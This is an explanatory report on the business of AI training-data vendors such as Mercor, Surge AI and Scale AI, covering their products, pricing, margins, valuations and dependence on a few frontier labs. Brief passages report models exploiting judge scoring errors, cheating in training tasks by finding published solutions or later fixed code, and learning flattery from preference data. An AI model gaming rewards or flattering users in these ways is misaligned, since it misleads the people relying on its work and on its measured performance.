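# How AI training-data vendors make money, and whether frontier labs will bring the work in-house

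## What training-data vendors sell and who buys it

Training-data vendors supply human-made or human-checked material for training and testing AI models. They sell most of it to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A lab first trains a language model on a very large amount of text, then moves to post-training, in which the model learns from examples, ratings and tasks. Vendors mainly serve this second stage. The best-known vendors are Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. Independent contractors do nearly all the writing, grading and checking, and a growing number of them are accountants, lawyers, doctors or scientists with years of experience.

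### One job, from order to delivery

Vendors also sell help in finding out where a model goes wrong. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a study for Scale AI, reports how 20 models did on 1,100 finance and law questions, broken down by skill. On corporate and international tax law, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.64 out of 1 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.16. Scale hopes that labs that see such gaps will come back to buy the data to close them, according to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature in The Verge.

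Vendors recruit professionals to produce the data that labs order. In its *Tax Accountant / Specialist* listing, Mercor sought certified public accountants and enrolled agents (practitioners licensed by the US tax authority to represent taxpayers) on behalf of "a leading AI lab", at $700 a task. Applicants needed a clear sub-specialty, such as partnerships or cross-border tax. They would draw on their own practice to write realistic scenarios, such as preparing a return, answering a notice from the tax authority or planning a client's estimated payments. They would also compare tax work produced by a model and explain its errors in writing. After the listing closed, Mercor directed late applicants to its *Finance Expert* listing, a standing pool from which it invites people when a new project needs them.

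An accountant on such a project might start from a client who moved from Ohio to California in June and sold shares both before and after. The accountant writes the case up as a question, with the client's identity removed, and then writes the answer a competent colleague would give. The accountant also writes a rubric, a list of criteria by which a person or a model can score any other answer. One criterion could be "Assigns each sale to the state where the client lived on that day." Scale's experts gave every criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, so an answer can lose points as well as earn them. One of their examples deducts points for bringing up Section 355 of the US tax code, which deals with corporate spin-offs, when it is irrelevant to the question.

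Other people then check the work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes how Surge AI does this. A second expert reviews the question and the rubric independently, a senior reviewer settles any disagreement, and a trial run against a frontier model shows whether the task is hard enough. The rubric's author also tests each criterion on the automated judge, a language model that will do the scoring later. The author grades an answer by hand and checks whether the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct grade flips and checks whether the judge's grade flips too. One criterion, that a poem should avoid alliteration, failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The author had to specify that alliteration meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words. Such errors matter in training because a model that can earn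 points from a scoring mistake tends to learn to exploit it.

Contractors see only their own part of the process. Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who had lost work to AI, described a Mercor project in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them". Several hundred people shared a chat channel and wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took hours and then went to reviewers. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model they were working on or what the project was for.

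The lab can use the finished tasks to train the model. The model attempts each question many times, the judge marks each attempt against the rubric, and the training strengthens whatever the better attempts did. An answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, so the model can learn even when no attempt is perfect. It learns nothing from a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails, which is why vendors work hard to get the difficulty right. Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 tasks of this kind. On tasks it had not seen, the model then met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria, almost matching a model about sixty times its size that had not had this training. Surge has an obvious interest in that result, though the gains did carry over to two outside tests.

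### The products

The tax job yields several products at once, and labs also order them singly.

Written demonstrations are complete answers for the model to imitate. For example, an accountant writes out how a self-employed designer should treat a home office for tax purposes. Contrary Research, which publishes research on private companies, noted in its profile of Mercor that people without special credentials can write demonstrations of everyday tasks such as summarising a text, while a legal analysis or a financial model takes an expert.

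Preference data consists of human judgments about which of two or more answers is better. The accountant reads two explanations of the same deduction and marks the sounder one. The lab uses many such choices to train a second model to predict what people would prefer, then uses those predictions to reward the original model. Much of ChatGPT's conversational manner comes from this method. The signal is crude, though. The Verge's reporters found that models learn superficial tricks from it, such as telling users that they have made an excellent point, more readily than habits such as checking facts.

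A rubric divides the judgment of an answer into many small criteria. In an example OpenAI published in a medical test, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, and the answer earns points for advising a pulse check, a defibrillator, CPR and 16 other things. A rubric can take ten hours or more to refine. People in the industry told The Verge that labs order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run.

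A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment is a simulated workplace or task in which a model practises, with an automatic check of whether it succeeded. For tax, it could be a mock accounting firm with a client's emails, a ledger and a spreadsheet program. The model has to complete the return, and a program checks its figures against the correct ones. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish the setting from the tasks that run inside it. A copy of a spreadsheet program can host hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds one. Accountants also design these settings. Mercor's *Accounting Expert* listing sought people with at least five years in senior posts to build "worlds" on two tracks, one under American accounting standards and one under international ones, and to write the accompanying reference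 documents and rubrics.

Test sets are tasks that a lab uses to measure a model and keeps out of its training, such as a few hundred tax questions with rubrics. The tasks themselves need not differ from training tasks. Surge used the same procedure to build its 1,000 training prompts and a separate set of 75 test prompts. The vendor Snorkel AI made 83 test tasks, in occupations from purchasing to bioinformatics, for *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's economic output per unit of energy. Each task came with a request, a rubric, source files, notes on the time taken, and two finished pieces of work, one by an unaided expert and one by an expert using AI. The typical task had six source files and took four hours of an expert's effort.

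Vendors also give some test sets away, which shows customers what their experts can do. Mercor, for example, released 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and lawyers, along with the simulated offices in which models attempt them (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). Paying customers mostly want training environments, however. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for these outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

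### From image labels to tax scenarios

The trade began with much simpler work. Thousands of people on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk earned pennies labelling pictures of dogs and cats for the big image collections of the early 2010s. Scale AI, founded in 2016, adapted this kind of crowd work to self-driving cars. Its workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones, using software that did part of the job.

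Chatbots led the labs to need workers with more expertise. Judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training, which a crowd paid by the click does not have. Edwin Chen started Surge AI in 2020 without outside money, after getting poor data from vendors while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Surge recruited more selectively than Scale and paid better. SiliconANGLE's *Data labeling startup Surge AI reportedly seeking $1B in first capital raise* (2025) contrasted Surge's highly trained contractors with the low-wage workers who made up most of Scale's workforce. That contrast was already fading, as Scale recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, which came out a few months later, and every contributor to the legal half held a law degree.

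Mercor began as a recruiting business. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in 2023, at 19, to match software engineers abroad with American start-ups, using a language model to conduct the interviews. Early in 2024 Scale asked them for 1,200 engineers to produce coding data. When the engineers complained of missing pay, Foody decided to deal with the labs directly. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 soon showed how far a model could get by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Code can be checked by running it, but legal briefs and tax memos have no such test, so the labs began paying professionals to write tests for them. Vendors still sell the older products alongside the new. Chen told The Verge that the forms of training data were "almost complementary to each other".

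Several rivals also came to the trade from recruitment or software. Handshake has run a job site for students and graduates since 2014 and began selling their expertise to labs in 2025. Turing, a staffing firm for software developers, moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022. Micro1 began by using AI interviews to recruit engineers. Invisible Technologies started as a personal-assistant service that passed tasks to workers overseas. Labelbox and Snorkel AI made data-labelling software before they offered people to do the labelling. Mechanize, which launched in 2025 with the stated aim of automating all work, sells environments. China has its own vendors, which are about half a year behind the American ones according to 虎嗅's article *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). The most talked-about is UniPat, founded by a former researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models.

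### The buyers and their choices

In 2025, investors and industry insiders estimated that about five companies accounted for the vast majority of spending. Makers of AI models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) reported on in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. These customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as younger labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. In a forecast for investors, Mercor expects their share to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells to banks and other large companies.

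Chinese labs also buy from American vendors. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more of that business, two people with knowledge of the plan told The Information (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

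A lab can get its tax data in six ways. The simplest is to buy a finished dataset. An environment start-up may sell the same product to several labs, or to one lab exclusively at a higher price. Some sellers never set out to make training data. 虎嗅 reported that a friend at DeepSeek advised the founder of a profitable app to give up the product and sell the records of how its users worked.

With a managed service, the lab describes what it needs, and the vendor splits the job into tasks, recruits and trains people, checks their work and delivers the data. Invisible Technologies works this way. The lab can instead rent people from a vendor, which finds and pays the accountants and charges the lab a marked-up hourly rate, while the lab's own researchers are more involved in the work. This is Mercor's main business, although its projects can also include a good deal of management. In a second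 listing titled *Accounting Expert*, Mercor told applicants that strong contributors go on to become reviewers and leads. It matters how much of the management a lab hands over. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard."

The lab can also contract with experts directly, which avoids the vendor's markup but leaves the lab to recruit, vet and train them and review their work. For *GDPval*, its test of office work, OpenAI required the professionals who wrote the tasks to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and to go through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 1,320 tasks then went through an average of five human reviews. The team thanked its "vendor partners", so OpenAI did not do all of this alone.

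A lab can go further and employ the experts. xAI's *Accounting Expert* (2026), a job listing from January, offered $45 to $100 an hour for people to solve accounting problems and criticise its model's answers, with fixed office hours and xAI's own labelling software. Direct contracting and employment both count as in-house work, because the lab recruits, pays and manages the people. Finally, a lab can buy a vendor. Meta came closest in June 2025, when it took a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive.

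Labs now combine several of these. All the large developers use more than one supplier, and many also have in-house teams that build environments. Barber and Denain reported that one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Some labs also work with software companies. Anthropic, for example, works with Benchling, which makes software for laboratory biologists. Meta owned nearly half of Scale but was still a customer of Mercor in the spring of 2026, and it paused that work only after a security breach.

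## How vendors turn contractor work into revenue and profit

However a lab orders its data, the vendor earns the difference between what the lab pays and what the vendor pays its workers. That difference depends on how the vendor charges, how much checking the work needs and whether the vendor can sell the same product more than once. The largest vendors are private and publish no accounts, so most of their figures come from leaked documents, founders' posts and analysts' estimates. Two smaller vendors, Innodata in the United States and Appen in Australia, are publicly traded and must publish their results.

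### How vendors charge

The simplest arrangement, and the one Mercor mostly uses, is a marked-up hourly rate. If an accountant earns $100 an hour, the vendor might bill the lab $150, which is a 50% mark-up on pay but a margin of only a third of the bill. Because the lab pays for hours, the vendor takes little risk on the quality of any one answer, but it earns nothing when nobody is working. Mercor typically charges 30% when it places someone directly with a client, according to *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances. If that 30% is a mark-up on $100 of pay, the bill is $130 and the vendor keeps 23% of it, but if it is a margin, the bill is about $143.

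Scale AI built its business by charging per task. Sacra's *Scale AI*, whose figures run to August 2024, lists prices of 2 cents an image and 6 cents an annotation, such as one box around one car, with discounts for customers who commit to a yearly volume. Charging per task rewards a vendor for making its workers faster. If a worker draws 100 boxes an hour, Scale collects $6. If software draws rough boxes first and the worker only corrects them, the worker might finish 300 an hour, and Scale would collect $18. The vendor keeps a larger share of that revenue if the worker's pay rises more slowly. Sacra put Scale's gross margin above 50% when Scale recruited most of its labellers in countries such as the Philippines and Kenya.

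When a lab pays for expert work per accepted task, the vendor bears the risk of bad work. Suppose a vendor pays accountants $700 for each tax problem and charges the lab $1,050. If the lab accepts everything, the margin is a third. If the lab rejects one problem in five and the vendor has already paid the accountants, five problems cost $3,500 and bring in $4,200, and the margin falls to 17%. This is a large part of why vendors check work so heavily before delivering it.

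In a managed project, the lab agrees a budget for a whole programme, and the vendor charges for organising the work as well as for doing it. According to Sacra's *Surge AI*, Surge sells bundles for large programmes as well as pricing by task, and it charges more for harder work and rarer expertise. Innodata signed a $29 million programme with a single customer in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kearing's *What Innodata (INOD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026). A signed programme does not guarantee income, however. In *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results* (2026), Innodata warned investors that customers can reduce, delay or cancel most of its data projects at will.

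When a vendor licenses ready-made data, by contrast, it pays for the work once and can sell it repeatedly. Mercor now lists "Off-the-shelf data" on its website. If a set of tax problems costs $200,000 to make and sells for $150,000 a copy, the vendor loses $50,000 with one sale, then makes a margin of 33% with two and 56% with three. But a lab gains no advantage from data its rivals also have, so it will pay less for a copy than for exclusive data.

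### One billed hour

For an hour of the accountant's work, the lab pays $150, the accountant gets $100 and the vendor has $50 left. A second accountant then checks the work. If checking takes six minutes for every hour of writing, at the same rate of pay, it costs $10. Unless the lab pays for the checking separately, the vendor is left with $40 instead of $50, and its gross margin falls from 33% to 27%.

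The remaining $40 has to cover the cost of recruiting the accountant, including interviews with rejected applicants. It also pays for the software the contractors use, the project managers who explain the lab's instructions, the sales staff, the engineers and the rent. Whatever is left is operating profit.

Innodata's results for 2025 give real proportions. It took in $251.7 million, spent $152.2 million on the direct cost of the work and spent $59.6 million on selling and administration. For the same $150 of revenue, that is about $91 for the work and $36 for overheads. Profit is about $25 before tax and $19 after it. These are the company's own unaudited figures, and they include a media-monitoring business with a gross margin of 54%. The data business alone had a gross margin of 39%. That is workable, but far below the margins of software, where serving one more customer costs very little.

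Vendors also have to wait for customers to pay. At the end of 2025, Innodata's customers owed it $46.5 million, about two months of revenue at that quarter's pace. That was $18.4 million more than a year earlier, and Innodata had to cover the increase with other cash while it kept paying its workers. This delay alone can leave a fast-growing vendor needing outside money even when it reports a profit.

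### Mercor's accounts

More is known about Mercor than about any other large private vendor because its financial documents leaked in July 2026. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $361 million. Makers of AI models accounted for 91% of the half-year's revenue, or roughly $559 million.

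Gross revenue counts everything that customers pay. 茄子, summarising the same documents, reported that about two thirds of it goes to contractors. On the figures for the first half of 2026, contractors received around $409 million and Mercor kept around $205 million as net revenue. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025, which gives a gross profit of about $97 million for that year, and it rose to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Gross profit for the first half of 2026 would be $166 million at a 27% margin and $203 million at 33%. The actual figure is probably nearer $203 million, since the second quarter brought in more revenue than the first.

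Mercor's 27% margin in 2025 means that 73% of its revenue went on direct costs. Either contractors received more than two thirds of revenue that year, or Mercor also counted other expenses, such as reviewers or computing, as direct costs. Sacra estimates contractors' share at 60% to 70%, which fits the 2026 margin better than the 2025 one.

Mercor has told investors to expect a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The table shows how large a change that would be per billed hour, assuming the expert's pay is the only direct cost.

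| Gross margin | What the lab pays if the expert still gets $100 | What the expert gets if the lab still pays $150 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $137 | $110 |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $149 | $101 |
| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $185 | $81 |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $227 | $66 |

Labs with several suppliers would resist paying 50% more for the same hour, and good experts would leave if their pay fell by a third. The forecast therefore makes sense only if Mercor sells more products that bring in revenue without a matching increase in paid hours. It moved in that direction in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a New York start-up that had spent two years building RL environments that copy business software. The forecast also depends on planned growth in sales outside the AI industry. Mercor wrote it for prospective investors, so it is best read as a plan.

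There is little evidence on profit after overheads. Sacra reports that Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025 and had positive free cash flow (more cash coming in than going out, after investment) by early 2026. One unusual overhead is inference (running AI models), on which Mercor spends three times as much as on its employees' salaries, according to its latest funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees. If they earned an average of $200,000, which is a guess, salaries would come to $80 million a year and inference to $240 million. Mercor's models do work that recruiters and managers would do elsewhere, but an inference bill of that size would still take up a good part of the money left after paying contractors.

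### What a $2 billion run rate measures

Foody wrote on X in July that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $2 billion means about $167 million in June. Mercor's $614 million for the half-year works out to an average of about $102 million a month. Both figures can be true if revenue was rising, since the five months other than June averaged about $89 million.

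Mercor's revenue must have risen slowly at first and then jumped, unless June was an unusually good month. Sacra estimates the company's run rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million, or about $63 million a month. Growing from there to $167 million by the same percentage every month would have produced about $694 million over the half-year, $80 million more than the documents show. Monthly revenue of $75 million, $78 million, $85 million, $95 million, $114 million and $167 million, for example, would match the documented total. Meta paused its work with Mercor in the spring, which may have held down revenue in the earlier months.

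Mercor had not brought in close to $2 billion in any twelve-month period by then. Even if all of its 2025 revenue had come in the second half of that year, its revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 would total $975 million. A run rate is a reasonable guide to the next year's revenue only when customers keep paying at the same pace, as software subscribers tend to, but labs buy data by the project. The Information warned about this when Mercor's run rate had just reached $100 million, telling readers not to treat AI start-ups' revenue as they once treated that of business software companies.

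Vendors' revenues are also hard to compare. Under common accounting rules, a company may report a customer's whole payment as revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it, but only its fee, or net revenue, if it merely arranges a sale between two other parties. A vendor that manages its contractors closely can argue for reporting the whole payment, while a recruitment agency that fills a post reports a fee. Two vendors with identical profits could therefore publish revenues that differ by a factor of three. Any comparison of Mercor with a software company, or with a vendor that reports net revenue, has to start from the money left after paying contractors.

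### What investors paid for

On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Part of the money went to employees selling their shares. Riley (2026) noted in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that the company has not said how much, so the amount left to spend on the business is unknown. Mercor's previous round, in October 2025, raised $350 million at a valuation of $10 billion.

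Whether Mercor's $20 billion valuation looks cheap or expensive depends on which measure of revenue is used. It is 10 times gross revenue at the June run rate of $2 billion, or 30 times net revenue if Mercor keeps a third of what customers pay. Sacra estimates that the run rate had reached $3 billion by the end of October, which would lower those multiples to about 7 and 20. The valuation was more than 20 times the gross revenue Mercor had actually received over the twelve months to June.

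Investors paid less for each dollar of run rate than they had a year earlier, as Mercor's valuation doubled while its run rate roughly quadrupled to $3 billion. The earlier valuation, $10 billion in October 2025, was about 13 times the run rate at the end of that year and nearly 50 times what Mercor kept of it at a 27% margin. Investors may have expected growth to slow or worried more about how few customers Mercor had. They are still assuming a lot. With no further growth, and at the margin Mercor forecasts for 2027, the new valuation would be 14 or 15 times the roughly $1.4 billion Mercor would keep each year before paying for staff or computing.

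During the talks, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, pointed to the use of gross revenue and to a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it.

### Surge and Scale

Surge AI grew larger with much less publicity. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue in 2024 at $1.2 billion, from about a dozen labs, with 130 full-time employees and around 50,000 contractors. That is more than $9 million of revenue per employee. Nobody outside the company knows what share Surge keeps, but a third would still be about $3 million per employee. Its reputation for quality lets it charge more than its rivals. Edwin Chen founded Surge without investors, so customers' payments had to fund its growth from the start, and Sacra reports that it has been profitable since launch.

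In July 2025 Surge opened talks about raising up to $1 billion, partly by selling existing shares. The reported valuation rose within the month from more than $15 billion to at least $25 billion. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives revenue of $1.4 billion for 2025, a top valuation of $30 billion and a 75% stake for Chen. On those numbers, Surge had nearly four times Mercor's revenue in 2025, and the talks valued it at around 20 times its own revenue. The gap with Mercor had narrowed a great deal by the middle of 2026, with Mercor's half-year revenue at $614 million.

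Scale AI manages data work for the makers of AI models and builds AI applications for companies and governments. The data business lost customers after Meta took a 49% stake in Scale. In September 2025 Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said that applications brought in $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large", according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. He said Scale had grown every month since the Meta deal three months earlier. Scale had also won a $99 million US Army contract and a Defense Department deal worth up to $100 million. Government work gives Scale some income that does not depend on the labs, though applications need engineers on the customer's side, which adds to the cost of delivering them.

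Meta paid about $14 billion for its stake in Scale, which valued the company at roughly $29 billion, or about 29 times the run rate Scale had claimed the previous August. Meta also got Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer, so the price is not a good measure of what a data business is worth.

| Vendor | Revenue | Date | Measure | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | January to June 2026 | Gross revenue over six months | Leaked documents, The Information |
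| Mercor | More than $2 billion | June 2026 | Annualised run rate | Chief executive's post, Riley |
| Mercor | $3 billion | End of October 2026 | Annualised run rate, gross | Analyst's estimate, Sacra |
| Mercor | $2.8 billion | End of 2026 | Forecast of run rate | Company's forecast to investors, 茄子 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Annualised run rate | Analyst's estimate, Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Revenue for the year | Press profile, Moreau |
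| Scale AI | Nearly $1 billion | August 2024 | Annualised run rate | Company's statement, Sacra |
| Scale AI, applications only | $200–300 million | September 2025 | Period not given | Interim chief executive, Axios |
| Innodata | $251.7 million | 2025 | Revenue for the year | Published results, unaudited, Innodata |

Sacra's estimate for Mercor in October is above the run rate that the company told investors to expect by the end of December. Either Mercor beat its plan by two months or the estimate is too high, and no published account settles which. The two figures for Surge suggest growth of about 17% in a year, but they measure different things and come from different people, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

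### When a large customer leaves

Innodata's 2026 results show that a vendor's profit can fall while its revenue rises. Its revenue grew from $90.1 million in the first quarter to $92.1 million in the second and $95.6 million in the third. Innodata's *Revenue Up 54% Year-Over-Year, Beats Consensus by 18%* (2026) gives a first-quarter adjusted gross margin of 47%, calculated before depreciation, staff share awards and one-off costs. The margin rose to 49% in the second quarter and fell to 40% in the third, when Innodata made about $7 million less adjusted gross profit than in the second quarter on $3.5 million more revenue. Rahul Singhal, the chief executive, said that margins vary with the mix of programmes, and that the company sometimes accepts less profitable work to build up a skill or win later business.

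Innodata's largest customer accounted for 56% of revenue in the first quarter and 37% in the second, according to Quartr's *Innodata (INOD) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That customer's spending fell from about $50 million to about $34 million. Innodata's revenue still grew because a second big technology company had increased its orders to 34% of the total. By the third quarter this newer customer was the largest, though it had supplied less than 5% of revenue a year before.

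Then, in mid-October, Innodata's historically largest customer ended a programme. Innodata expects the loss to cut its fourth-quarter revenue by about $12 million, an eighth of the previous quarter's total. Singhal expected new programmes from the same customer to make up for the loss by early 2027, although Kearing reported that the company was still discussing them. Some of the workers can move to other projects, depending on their skills and on whether another customer is training a model at the time.

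Unlike Innodata, Appen was not growing fast enough to make up for such a loss. For years Appen recruited large numbers of part-time workers around the world to label data and judge search results, and Google was its biggest customer. In January 2024 Appen told the Australian Securities Exchange that Google would end its contract in March and had given no warning of the decision. Google had accounted for $82.8 million of Appen's $273 million in revenue in 2023, or about 30%.

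Appen earned a 26% gross margin on Google's work, so losing it directly reduced gross profit by about $21.5 million a year. When a customer leaves, a vendor stops paying the contractors who served it, which offsets most of the lost revenue. But the vendor still has to pay for its offices, managers and software with what it earns from other customers. This was hard for Appen because it was already losing money, and its revenue had fallen by about 30% in 2023, from $388 million the year before. In 2024 revenue fell again, to about $234 million, even though its Chinese business and its generative AI work grew.

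Mercor has not published how much each lab spends with it. If one lab accounted for the same share of Mercor's revenue as Google did of Appen's, losing that lab would have reduced Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 by about $184 million and its gross profit by about $61 million. Salaries for 400 people averaging $200,000 a year would total about $40 million over the same six months. Mercor could cut contractors' hours within days, but cutting its own staff and computing would take longer. It would also have to replace the lost work, and there are few possible buyers that it doesn't already serve.

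## Why spending on training data has grown

Vendors have few customers, but those customers have kept ordering more. Mercor took in more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the growth at Mercor and Surge came from customers who left Scale, which did not add to total spending. The rest came because labs now order work that costs far more per item, they want it for hundreds of occupations, and more companies train models. Vendors publish no data showing how much each cause contributed.

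### From ratings to whole jobs

In 2024, Scale listed a price of 6 cents for drawing one box around one car. In early 2026, the people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly priced one RL task at $200 to $2,000. A lab could have bought more than 11,000 boxes for the price of a $700 task.

The change began with maths and coding, the subjects on which OpenAI trained o1. Maths tasks are cheap to produce because they need only a question and an answer, but one founder told Barber and Denain that practice on them carries over poorly to other skills. Coding tasks have become more elaborate. In early ones, a model had to fix a bug so that a set of tests would pass. In newer ones, it works with the tools a programmer uses all day, including a code editor and a project tracker. The founders expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating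 customer records. For these tasks, someone has to make the software, its files, the instructions and the automatic check.

Labs also use up tasks as their models improve. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task in at least 2% or 3% of its attempts, or once in 64 or 128, because a task with a lower success rate may be impossible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a lab might drop the task and move on to harder ones. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher 2026) describes the same cycle from the vendors' side. A lab trains its model, finds out what the model still can't do, and comes back for new workplaces and better ways of grading.

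Computing costs give labs a reason to pay for quality. Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. If a lab can choose between $200 tasks, of which 30% are faulty, and $700 tasks, of which 5% are, each sound task costs about $3,700 from the cheaper supplier and $3,300 from the more expensive one, including computing. Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, but in this example the $700 tasks would be the better value at any computing cost above about $1,200 a task.

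A faulty task can waste money or, worse, teach a model to cheat by rewarding it for exploiting loopholes. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about models that searched for a published solution, or looked ahead to a later version of the code in which a programmer had already fixed the bug. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes, and paying people to find them adds to the cost.

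### What environments cost and who builds them

Prices vary widely with how faithful the copy is and how many tasks come with it. Barber and Denain gathered the following figures from their interviews and from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| What the lab buys | Price in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| One task | Mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
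| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with an environment start-up | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the price of a shared copy |

A lab can spread the cost of a copied application over many tasks. If 300 tasks run inside a $300,000 copy of Slack, the copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task. A $20,000 website would add only $67, but a researcher at one lab complained that many cheap copies are buggy, AI-generated sites that are useless for training.

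The premium for exclusivity roughly matches the sales that the vendor gives up. The set of tax problems costs $200,000 to make and sells for $150,000 a copy. An exclusive buyer would pay $600,000 to $750,000, as much as four or five ordinary buyers. Since about five companies account for most spending, the exclusive buyer is paying for nearly the whole market. In return, its rivals cannot train on the same tasks. The vendor gets its money at once and avoids the risk that other buyers never appear.

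Specialised start-ups and labs' own teams build many of these environments. Software companies sometimes help, since they know their products best. OpenAI, for example, has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, though Barber and Denain did not know the exact terms. Other companies are hostile. Amazon has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site, which gives labs one more reason to want a copy of the site.

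The older vendors, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, sell environments too. Their main advantage, in one founder's words, is that "they have the guys", so they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. But finding accountants takes different skills from rebuilding accounting software. Mercor gained the ability to rebuild software when it bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications, according to Foody. At the prices in the table, 200 such applications would cost a lab between $4 million and $60 million. Mercor's experts can now write tasks inside software that Mercor owns, and Mercor can sell that software again to other customers.

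The purchase also protects Mercor if labs' needs change. 茄子 reported that some researchers think environments could replace human feedback for some purposes, although Mercor maintains that fields such as law will still need human experts. So far, building environments has taken a lot of expert time. For Mercor's APEX-Agents test, 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience each spent five to ten days constructing simulated firms. If they all worked full days at $100 an hour, that stage alone would have cost about $1 million to $2 million.

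A vendor can lose its customers even while the market grows rapidly. *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, Palazzolo's article for The Information, argued that environment start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over one another, and noted that Anthropic has tried many of them. Dagher disagrees, arguing that vendors' accumulated know-how makes them too costly to replace. He cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. Dagher wants the government to protect that know-how, so he has a reason to stress it. A market can also be concentrated even when its customers switch easily, and the large labs all use several suppliers.

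### Covering hundreds of occupations

A model that can do an accountant's work may still be poor at a pharmacist's. To find out, a lab needs realistic tasks from both jobs, written by people who know each one. OpenAI has been collecting tasks from across the economy through Project Stagecraft, which Handshake runs. Business Insider revealed the project on 1 April 2026, according to DigitalToday, a technology news site. Between 3,000 and 4,000 freelancers were working on it, in more than 400 occupations. The Technology Express lists commercial pilots, soil scientists and agricultural managers among the occupations.

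Contributors start by choosing a "job persona" based on their own experience. They write a request like one they might send to a colleague, with the background, the goal, any reference material and a description of the finished product. In one example, a specialist nurse needs a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease. Every step must be possible on a computer, because the project covers "knowledge work, not physical labor". The guidelines tell contributors to describe the work as people in the occupation do it, and not to guess what an AI would need to be told.

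Handshake reviews each submission twice, and in one review someone from the industry checks the details of the job. OpenAI reportedly does a third review itself. According to the training guide, Stagecraft is meant to map "economically relevant tasks" and evaluate the model. DigitalToday reports that the material is also used to train ChatGPT.

One contractor said that Stagecraft freelancers earn at least $50 an hour. Some accounts also mention $500, but that figure comes from Handshake's listings for expert work, which DigitalToday reports had no direct link to OpenAI. Stagecraft's top rate is therefore unknown. If everyone worked ten hours a week at the minimum rate, contractors' pay would total $1.5 million to $2 million a week, before Handshake's charges.

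That works out to only seven to ten contributors per occupation. Each occupation needs its own recruits and reviewers, so the cost of finding them is spread over a small number of tasks. A vendor with a large pool can spread that cost over several customers. Foody says Mercor's network has more than five million experts and that the United States has more than 800 distinct occupations. If Stagecraft counts occupations in a comparable way, it has reached about half of them.

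OpenAI and Handshake have also asked contractors for work they did in real jobs, according to a Wired report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. The companies wanted the original spreadsheets, presentations or code along with the manager's request, and preferred complex work that had taken a long time. OpenAI told contributors to remove confidential details first and offered a ChatGPT tool to help. Such files show what employers actually ask for, which an expert inventing a scenario might get wrong.

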